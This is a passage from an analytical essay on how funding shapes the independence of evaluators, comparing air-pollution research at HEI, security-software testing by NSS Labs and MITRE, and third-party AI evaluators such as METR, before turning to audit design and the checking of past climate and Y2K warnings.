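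Opponents in Congress were not satisfied, and in 2013 the House science committee, under the Texas Republican Lamar Smith, subpoenaed EPA for the data from these studies. Dockery told The Harvard Crimson that releasing volunteers' personal data would be unethical. In 2018 EPA, under President Trump, proposed to restrict its use of research whose data were not public. Supporters called such research "secret science" and seldom mentioned that outsiders had already spent two and a half years examining the air pollution data. EPA completed the rule in January 2021, and a court threw it out within weeks.

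More recent fights over the limits have been less about the data. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the history in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). In 2020 EPA kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, citing uncertainties in the health studies. Its scientific advisers had disagreed. By 2024, after considering newer research, the advisers agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and EPA lowered the limit to 9.

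In November 2025 EPA changed sides and asked the court to strike down its own rule, arguing that it had exceeded its legal authority and ignored the costs. The court refused in June 2026, and the Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In January, Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that EPA had also decided to stop calculating the monetary value of better health when it sets pollution limits.

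Separating funders from researchers can protect the findings but doesn't ensure that anyone uses them. An agency can ignore the research without disputing it, by leaving the health benefits out of its calculations.

### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

HEI's accounts for the year to June 2025 show a large change in what EPA pays for.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution and health | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
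| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| HEI's net assets at the end of the year | $8.37 million | $5.88 million |

If we compare only EPA's air pollution grants with the industry money, EPA's share fell from 45% to 30%, a fairly uneven split. But EPA's total payments to HEI rose slightly, from $6.7 million to $7.4 million, because it bought much more energy research. The accounts don't explain the change, and some of it may reflect when bills came due. Still, a funder usually has more say over the research question in a contract than in a grant, so the shift toward contracts may weaken that part of the firewall.

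Cuts at EPA may bring more pressure. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by 54%, to $4.16 billion (EPA, 2025). Congress rejected the deepest cuts, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*. EPA has also been closing its research office, which HEI lists as a sponsor. The National Environmental Health Association (2026) objected that environmental laws depend on the office's long-term research.

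HEI's bigger problem is that its two main funders may no longer want different things. By late 2025 EPA was agreeing in court with the industry groups that opposed the lower particle limit. If both funders prefer weaker limits, equal contributions don't balance their influence, and HEI has to rely entirely on its committees for its independence.

However, the industry's record is encouraging. Ford, General Motors, Toyota and many others were still funding HEI in 2025, a quarter of a century after it confirmed research that had cost polluters a lot of money. HEI published eight research reports in its main programme in 2025.

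### When the seller pays for the test

A company buying security software has a problem a bit like EPA's. It can't easily check whether the product stops attacks, so it looks for tests by someone independent. But vendors often pay for these tests.

A vendor can get a flattering result from an honest laboratory. Suppose a product is equally likely to score 85% or 95%, depending on which attacks the laboratory happens to try, so that it averages 90%. If the vendor pays for four private tests and publishes only the best, it can advertise a score of 95% about 15 times out of 16.

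A product's settings also affect its test results. Software set to block almost everything will catch nearly all attacks, but no office could work with it. Similarly, an expert who always warns of danger will never miss one. After one round of tests in 2025, an analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said vendors who boast of 100% scores are probably showing only the results they like, using settings that are "unrealistic for a real-world environment", or treating the test as a contest.

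### The NSS Labs disputes

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, tried to work both for vendors and independently of them. CrowdStrike hired it in 2016 to test its Falcon software privately, then ended the arrangement because it thought the tests were poor. CrowdStrike complained, for example, that the tests treated ordinary programs like Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then bought Falcon through a reseller and tested it anyway.

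In February 2017 CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs publishing its "caution" rating of CrowdStrike's Falcon. The judge refused and NSS Labs published, as TechTarget reported. The two later settled, and NSS Labs admitted that its test had been inaccurate, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*. The admission may have been a condition of the settlement, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a tester can be free of a vendor's control and still get the answer wrong. HEI guards against such errors with its review committee, and NSS Labs had no real equivalent.

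Vendors and testers already had a body that was supposed to prevent such arguments, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry* describes it as a nonprofit set up in 2008 to improve tests of security software. Its members include CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, and at the time also included NSS Labs. It adopted its first testing standard in May 2018, according to MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs Sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec Claiming Security Testing Conspiracy* (2018). To comply, a tester has to notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before starting, so that vendors can point out problems (TechTarget quotes the rule).

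Advance notice might have prevented a bad test of Falcon, but it also gives vendors time to prepare, which they won't have when someone attacks their customers.

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, alleging that they had agreed to boycott testers who didn't comply with the standard. According to PYMNTS, NSS Labs also alleged that the vendors had threatened to stop doing business with testers who voted against it. NSS Labs objected to licence terms that barred customers from testing software without the vendor's permission. Such terms let a vendor block a test even if it pays the tester nothing.

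No court decided whether there had been a conspiracy. A judge dismissed the complaint in August 2019, and NSS Labs dropped an amended version that December, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that defended Symantec. NSS Labs, which closed in 2020, could have lost customers because of the standard, so it had its own reasons to attack it.

### Leaving the test

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, runs a better-known set of tests, the ATT&CK Evaluations. Its staff imitate the methods of real hackers and record what each product detects. MITRE chooses the attacks and publishes the details for every product that takes part. It doesn't name a winner, so any vendor can claim to have won.

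Taking part in MITRE's evaluations is voluntary, and fewer vendors now do. Techzine counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did the same in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) noted that Microsoft had used earlier results in its advertising.

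The vendors said the tests took up too much of their engineers' time. SentinelOne (2025) wrote that it wanted to concentrate on its products, and praised MITRE. Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason and mentioned that it had detected 100% of the techniques in the previous two rounds. The engineers may have been busy, but a company with two perfect scores also has a reason to avoid a third test, since it can only match those scores or do worse.

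When three of the biggest vendors leave a security product test in the same year, buyers can't tell whether a vendor was too busy to take part or feared a poor result. The theory of verifiable claims suggests that buyers should assume the worst about any vendor that stays out, but that works badly in this situation.

Withdrawal also does more damage to MITRE's tests than it would to HEI's research. Researchers could go on studying exhaust from Ford's cars if Ford stopped paying HEI, but when Microsoft leaves MITRE's tests, its product disappears from the results.

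### The two arrangements compared

The table shows whether each decision is out of the hands of the sponsor or vendor.

| Decision | HEI | Private test that a vendor pays for | MITRE's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Mostly: sponsors support a broad subject, and a committee picks the studies | No | Yes: MITRE picks the attacks |
| The researchers | Yes | No: the vendor picks the laboratory | Yes |
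| The data | Yes: HEI audits studies and gives outsiders access | No | Partly: a vendor can keep its product out |
| Publication | Yes | No: the vendor normally decides | Yes, for products that take part |
| Renewal | No, though having many sponsors helps | No | No |

HEI keeps funders away from findings much better than private tests do, and somewhat better than MITRE does. None of them solves the problem of renewal, which the outside evaluators who test AI companies' models also face.

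For decades, under presidents of both parties, EPA used the research that HEI checked to set limits that cost industry a lot of money. It is harder to say how much of that was due to HEI, since EPA had accepted the two studies before the reanalysis and many later studies had similar results.

There is less evidence about buyers of security software. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from a firm that advises such buyers, strongly supports independent tests because security products can be "a black box". Vendors advertised good results, so they evidently thought these would impress customers. But three large vendors judged that they could skip the 2025 tests without losing too many sales.

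## Who pays the evaluators of AI companies

An AI company can refuse an outside evaluation as easily as Microsoft withdrew from MITRE's tests. The company also holds most of what an evaluator needs to see, including unreleased models and their training records. Evaluators also need an income, and much of the money in their field comes from AI companies or their early investors.

The best-known third-party evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It tests what the most advanced AI systems can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have tried out risk assessments with it.

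### What METR accepts and refuses

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters.

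METR used to be less strict about donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated forum post that METR was open to them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's "conflicting incentives". METR needed the money because it was competing for staff with the companies it evaluates, where pay was rising very fast.

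METR can probably afford the stricter rule now. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic scheme (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months (METR, *Updates*).

METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word, and METR describes the free tokens it gets as "significant". SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that refusing cash while taking tokens worth millions of dollars isn't independence.

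It would be odd to charge an inspector for entering the building, so free tokens for testing a company's own model seem harmless.

But METR also uses them for other research and for engineering, where they look much more like a gift because METR would otherwise have to pay for them. METR doesn't give their dollar value, which would help, although Barrios and colleagues found that the size of a payment had surprisingly little effect on how far people's trust fell.

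### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

The harsher accusation is that Anthropic's money reaches METR through philanthropy. Posting on X, Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. Bass concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

The couple replied that they had moved their early stake into a nonprofit, but that doesn't establish how large the stake is, and Bass's figures are unconfirmed. Even if they are correct, the conclusion about METR doesn't follow from them. METR thanks more than a dozen donors by name, and neither Good Ventures nor the couple's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, is among them, though the list is incomplete because it ends with "many others".

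Gyges found that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of that total. Epoch AI, by contrast, gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient.

The donors METR does name give critics a better argument. In May 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn had led its first big funding round and that Eric Schmidt had taken part. METR's list includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer has been Tallinn. Their 2021 investments don't show what either man owns today, but a reader of METR's list would have to know all this already to see the connection.

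An invented example shows how much an evaluator might lose by criticizing a company whose shares its donor owns. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 70% of it in Anthropic shares, and gives away 5% a year, including $10 million to an evaluator. If the evaluator publishes a damning report that lowers the share price by 10%, the foundation loses $700 million, or 7% of its wealth. If it then cuts every grant in proportion, the evaluator loses $700,000 a year. A single report would rarely move the price of such a large company that much. An evaluator caught going easy on Anthropic would probably lose far more than that.

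The direct financial incentive looks weak. The more likely problem seems to be that donors who believe in Anthropic would choose to fund evaluators who think the same way, even if nobody mentions the share price. Moving shares into a nonprofit removes the donors' personal profit, but it doesn't help with this problem, and it ties their grant budget to Anthropic's success.

### What METR may publish

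In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, lasting, "employee-like" access. He compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

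Anthropic says it has this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information could help criminals, and some, such as how much computing power the company uses, could help competitors. Evaluators can look at the secret material and tell the public their conclusions.

But Anthropic keeps some power over what they publish. The terms have varied, as three METR documents from October and November 2026 show.

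| Document | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto publication or remove anything, but removed nothing |
| Evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model, plus some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit METR's draft, which METR then approved |
| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | About 11 weeks of internal data, and interviews with staff | Could remove non-public information, and removed a lot |

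In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they had agreed to the veto before Anthropic offered wider access, and that they expected different terms in future. They made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos under an unpaid agreement.

The third document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most informative about the new arrangement's limits. METR explained that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR had kept the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up its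 competitors.

That reason is plausible and also convenient, like Douglas Dockery's reason for not handing over death records. Another evaluator could check METR's evidence in confidence, as Krewski's team checked Dockery's. Until one does, readers have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can evaluate the evaluators. She wrote that if evaluators publish only a verdict, it is very hard to tell whether they did a good job, and companies can get away with picking friendly evaluators. She thought an earlier METR investigation of an incident at OpenAI came close to this standard, and that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November assessment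 lacks most of the best evidence, so its readers are not in that position.

Anthropic's right to remove trade secrets may bother readers more than METR's free tokens do. In a survey by Barrios and colleagues, a company's control over research reduced trust more than its payments did. The survey was about economics papers rather than safety assessments, and a right to remove trade secrets is narrower than a right to review everything. Still, the result suggests that METR would gain more credibility from tighter limits on Anthropic's redactions than from paying for its own tokens.

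METR's independence is hard to judge by whether its findings hurt Anthropic, because the same finding can both hurt and help the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was awkward for Amodei, who had just urged the industry to slow down, but it was also good publicity for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public a few weeks later.

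### Friends and former colleagues

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for disclosing this but thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Accounting rules treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict of interest.

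Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, a major funder, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees also used to hold senior jobs at Coefficient.

Joe Bak-Coleman makes a similar argument about the whole field in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He looked at the 12 member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for evaluators, and traced how people move among AI companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who went from OpenAI to a university research centre and then to Longview Philanthropy, and now runs the evaluator Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell.

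Most people would reasonably be suspicious of evaluators who used to work at AI companies, but former employees aren't necessarily loyal. Hedley, for instance, gave an unflattering account of OpenAI's leaders. Banning everyone who has worked at an AI company would also exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. Michael Osterholm made the same argument for keeping flu experts with company ties.

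Bak-Coleman's map can't show whether any of these ties changed a finding. He acknowledges this, saying his concern is the structure and how the public sees it, not individuals' intentions. For that purpose he borrows a test from METR's conflict of interest policy, under which staff must write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Judging by the experiments on disclosure, the answer will often be yes.

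### Gaps in the evaluators' standard

The forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators wrote the standard for their own work. METR fills in the AEF-1 checklist in its reports.

A second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the standard has loopholes. The most convincing example is that AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

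One of the people who worked on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures in the same report. To its credit, METR disclosed more than the checklist required, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have filled in the same form and kept quiet. Bak-Coleman also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The checklist did not include his old job.

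AEF-1 does have a broader requirement that evaluators clearly disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Recent employment and talks about a future job surely count as potential conflicts, so the requirement arguably covers both. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. Adding a question about employment in the past four years and any current job talks would close most of this gap with almost no effort.

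His complaint about competitors is weaker. AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its evaluator but doesn't bar the company's rivals from doing so. In November OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that another clause would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. An evaluator partly owned by a rival also has less reason to be lenient with OpenAI, though it might be too harsh. American medical guideline panels handle such conflicts sensibly by letting members with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote.

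He also objects that the standard is lenient about relatives and friends, and that donors may hold AI shares that no one has to disclose. METR's list of donors, for example, doesn't mention their investments.

### Six evaluators and 5,300 employees

Evaluators need AI companies to invite them back, and disclosure can't change that. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice", whereas a bank can't throw out a government supervisor. Bak-Coleman likewise thinks AEF-1 can't stop companies from having leverage over evaluators through future access.

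Ending METR's access would do Anthropic some harm. It promised this access in public, and it is now a listed company whose investors would notice if METR's team suddenly left. METR also works with several companies, so no single one can shut it down, just as having many sponsors protects the Health Effects Institute. A company is more likely to quietly narrow an evaluator's access than to end it. After Sam Altman pledged employee-level access at OpenAI too, the company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

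*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight". This partly answers Gyges's accusation that METR failed to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. But the statement concerned informal tests of much older models, and METR's staff now work inside the company.

Evaluators are also few compared with the staff of the companies they examine. Six evaluators inside a company of 5,300 means one for almost 900 employees, and they can look at only a small part of what goes on there. Gyges put METR's whole staff at about 35 and joked that too few of them do the relevant work to start a poker game. That is unfair, since METR names 25 technical staff.

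### Anthropic pays Accenture

A large consulting firm could supply many more evaluators. On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

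Anthropic pays for this work directly. When it announced the funding, it said that the money should come from a common pool or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. The admission is accurate, though easy to mock, and critics can later hold the company to it.

Accenture's business ties to Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the payment. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two firms had set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt AI, so if its evaluators found something alarming in Claude, they would damage a product their colleagues had spent months recommending to clients.

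On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists three things an embedded evaluator must avoid: ownership or control by a frontier AI company, other significant business with one, and any reward that depends on the evaluator's findings. Accenture clearly fails the condition about other business. METR meets all three conditions if free tokens don't count as business.

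Anthropic has one tiny, fairly independent evaluator and an enormous one that sells Anthropic's products. A rule against evaluators doing other business with the companies they evaluate is a good one, but the letter's signatories have an interest in it too, because it would keep big consulting firms out of a market where many of the signatories hope to work.

### Other ways to pay

Several people have proposed ways to loosen the tie between the company and its evaluator.

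| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators may not hold shares in the company | Direct profit from a kind report | Donors' shares, friendships and future jobs |
| Companies pay into a common pool | Fear of losing one company's fees | Interests that all the companies share |
| Companies pay but don't choose | Shopping around for a friendly evaluator | The need for someone trustworthy to choose |
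| A public body assigns the evaluator | The same shopping around | Governments with interests of their own |
| The law requires an audit | The company's power to refuse | Who chooses and pays, unless the law settles it |

Anthropic already says that its evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises the views of a speaker who suggested both pooled industry funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". He was most confident that the field needs some explicit policy, because without one he expects it to drift towards company money and weak standards, as he thinks financial auditing did.

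The best evidence for these ideas comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to get pollution audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors had routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The new system made their reports much more truthful, and the plants then cut their pollution.

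The experiment shows that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make audits more accurate, although it can't show which change helped most. The result may transfer poorly to AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney again to see whether the first inspector lied, but nobody can yet recheck an assessment of whether humans might lose control of an AI system in that way. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that the companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify.

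Evaluators disagree about what to do in the meantime. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can verify or refute. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish the evidence. Apollo's approach would eventually make evaluators easier to check, because two could test the same claim and compare answers. Until companies make such claims, though, evaluations depend heavily on the evaluators' judgement, which is where a conflict of interest can do the most harm.

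*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, recommends copying Germany's TÜV, a system of technical inspection bodies that dates back to the era of steam boiler explosions. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and more than 30 other experts published a framework for audits with four levels of assurance. According to The Decoder, the lowest level roughly matches today's limited tests, and the highest would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

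Brundage's own institute, AVERI, accepts donations that METR would refuse. Some of the $7.5 million it has raised came from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents this as a point in its favour, because the donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but they probably also own shares in their employers, and a sceptic has no way to tell whether they care more about accountability or their shares.

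### The Accord and the Illinois law

The United States still relies mostly on voluntary promises from AI companies. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before those standards exist.

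The deadline could worsen the shortage of independent evaluators. Six very large companies need auditors within weeks, and METR and its peers can't grow that fast. Big consulting firms can, but most of them probably sell or use those companies' products, as Accenture does. The pledge is also loose enough that OpenAI could say its agreements with four assessors satisfy it.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The legal duty addresses Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can opt out whenever it likes. But a company could still choose the most agreeable auditor, which is what went wrong in Gujarat, where audits were also compulsory.

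### Charity from Anthropic's shares

Money with no link to AI companies may become a smaller share of evaluators' funding. If Anthropic's founders gave away 1% of their $112 billion pledge each year, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026. They may not give much of it to AI safety, or may not keep the pledge. But even a small part of that money could make them the biggest funders of the people who evaluate their company.

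METR bans donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?*. This would keep out gifts that the founders make or direct while they work at the company. It doesn't obviously cover gifts from former employees, gifts from a foundation that holds Anthropic shares but whose own staff choose its grants, or an Anthropic engineer's gift to a pooled fund that later supports METR. METR already receives money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's.

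METR could refuse all such money, but that would get harder as more of its potential donors owned AI shares, and rivals with looser rules could outspend it and hire its staff. As an easier first step, evaluators could publish, next to each large donor's name, roughly how much of that donor's wealth is in the companies they evaluate. Donors could also sell the shares before they give, so that an evaluator's budget would no longer rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, though donors might still have friends at the company.

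## Warnings checked against what happened

Anyone can check whether a forecast came true without knowing who paid the forecaster. Researchers could therefore answer the self-interest charge better with a record of tested predictions than with a disclosure form. But many warnings are too vague to test, and a correct warning may never come true if people act on it.

### What a testable warning needs

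A testable warning states an event, a date, a probability and any condition, such as "if nothing is done". An example would be "Unless companies repair their computers, there is a 60% chance that London loses power for a day in January 2000". In June 1998, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the year 2000 computer problem, said he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or cause a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. His statement was honest, but so broad that almost no outcome could have proved him wrong.

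One event rarely shows whether a probability was right either. A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance may have been unlucky if it happens, but if she makes a hundred such forecasts and 40 come true, she is bad at forecasting.

Warnings are harder to check when people act on them, and the best evidence then usually comes from places that didn't act. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that a computer fault is serious, and that repairs would stop a serious fault from doing damage 95% of the time. They pay for the repairs and nothing goes wrong. The chance that the fault was serious falls only to 59%, because this outcome was likely either way. Now suppose a neighbouring country with the same computers makes no repairs, and a serious fault would have had only a 10% chance of doing no damage there. If nothing goes wrong there either, that result alone would lower the original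 60% estimate to 13%.

Modellers who make "what if" projections have a similar problem. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) gives an example in which two sets of projections estimate the size of an epidemic at low and high vaccination rates. Both sets can be equally wrong about the epidemic that happens, yet one can be more wrong than the other about the epidemics that nobody can observe, which would have happened at the vaccination rates the modellers assumed.

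### Seventeen climate projections

Climate models project how much the world will warm if greenhouse gases rise by a certain amount. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with later temperatures, through 2017 at the latest. They used five temperature records, including those of CRU and Berkeley Earth.

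Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

Hausfather and colleagues then corrected for emissions. A modeller who gets all the physics right will still be wrong about the temperature if people burn less coal than expected. Some old models assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, according to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, and Hausfather and colleagues found that some projections were as much as 40 parts per million too high. So they compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other pollution cause. If Δ*T* is the warming and Δ*F* the change in forcing, the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide is roughly:

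3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

For example, if a model projects 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts per square metre of extra heating, and the world then warms by 0.4°C from 0.8 watts, both imply 1.85°C of warming for a doubling of CO2. The temperature forecast is 50% too high only because the modeller expected too much pollution. When judged on warming relative to heating, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

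The correction didn't always make the projections look better, which is some evidence that it wasn't just an excuse. One projection from 1970 matched the observed temperature but failed the corrected test. Several other models from the 1970s got the temperature about right partly because they left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide and didn't account for how slowly the ocean warms, and these two errors cancelled out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting no change, the 17 projections averaged 0.69 both with and without the correction.

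The most famous projection was less accurate than average. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen published three scenarios, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. The one he called perhaps the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, which explains roughly half of the error. Its warming per unit of forcing also looks about 20% too high, though that difference is within the margin of error.

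A government setting climate policy in 1988 needed a good guess about emissions as well as good physics. Scientists who wanted to exaggerate warming could assume high emissions, and most of the older projections did overestimate carbon dioxide. But Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic tendency to overestimate warming. The projections from the 1970s are especially impressive because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

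Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers who made this check, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, so he had a stake in the result. The team published its data and code, so critics can repeat the work. But it tested only global temperature, and accurate temperature projections don't show that claims about damage are also accurate. The IPCC, for example, gave a mistaken date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. Watson-Parris (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, proposes a broader test that includes regional temperature and rainfall and compares models with observations from after 2015.

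Hausfather and colleagues hoped to reduce public confusion about old models, but they didn't test whether their results changed anyone's mind. The megastudy on trust in climate scientists comes closer to such a test because it includes a message about the accuracy of models.

### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault rather than an attack, but warnings about it had an unusually exact date. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and suffered only minor faults.

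One of the few warnings with a number was badly wrong. In 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported experts' estimates that the Y2K bug would cause 1% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. With up to 25 billion chips in the world, that meant as many as 250 million to 750 million failures. By late 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, or about 250,000 chips. Repairs don't explain this gap, since the new figure came from testing chips before 2000.

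In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin compared places that spent heavily on the Y2K problem with places that didn't. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. That November, a British organisation called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries around New Year, but those countries had no serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also had few problems, if any, when they reopened in January.

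Defenders of the spending suggested that less prepared countries were also less technically advanced. Quiggin thought this absurd for Italy, and argued that countries with older computers should have had more trouble. Defenders also argued that latecomers borrowed American solutions. Quiggin replied that Australia could have waited and done the same, and that borrowing would hardly have helped if engineers really needed to check every device.

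The Senate committee had some better explanations. Other countries may have made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and many organisations temporarily set their clocks back. Countries also had little reason to admit to faults. Thirty-two of them reported no incidents on an official website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. Bennett said people abroad were often too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

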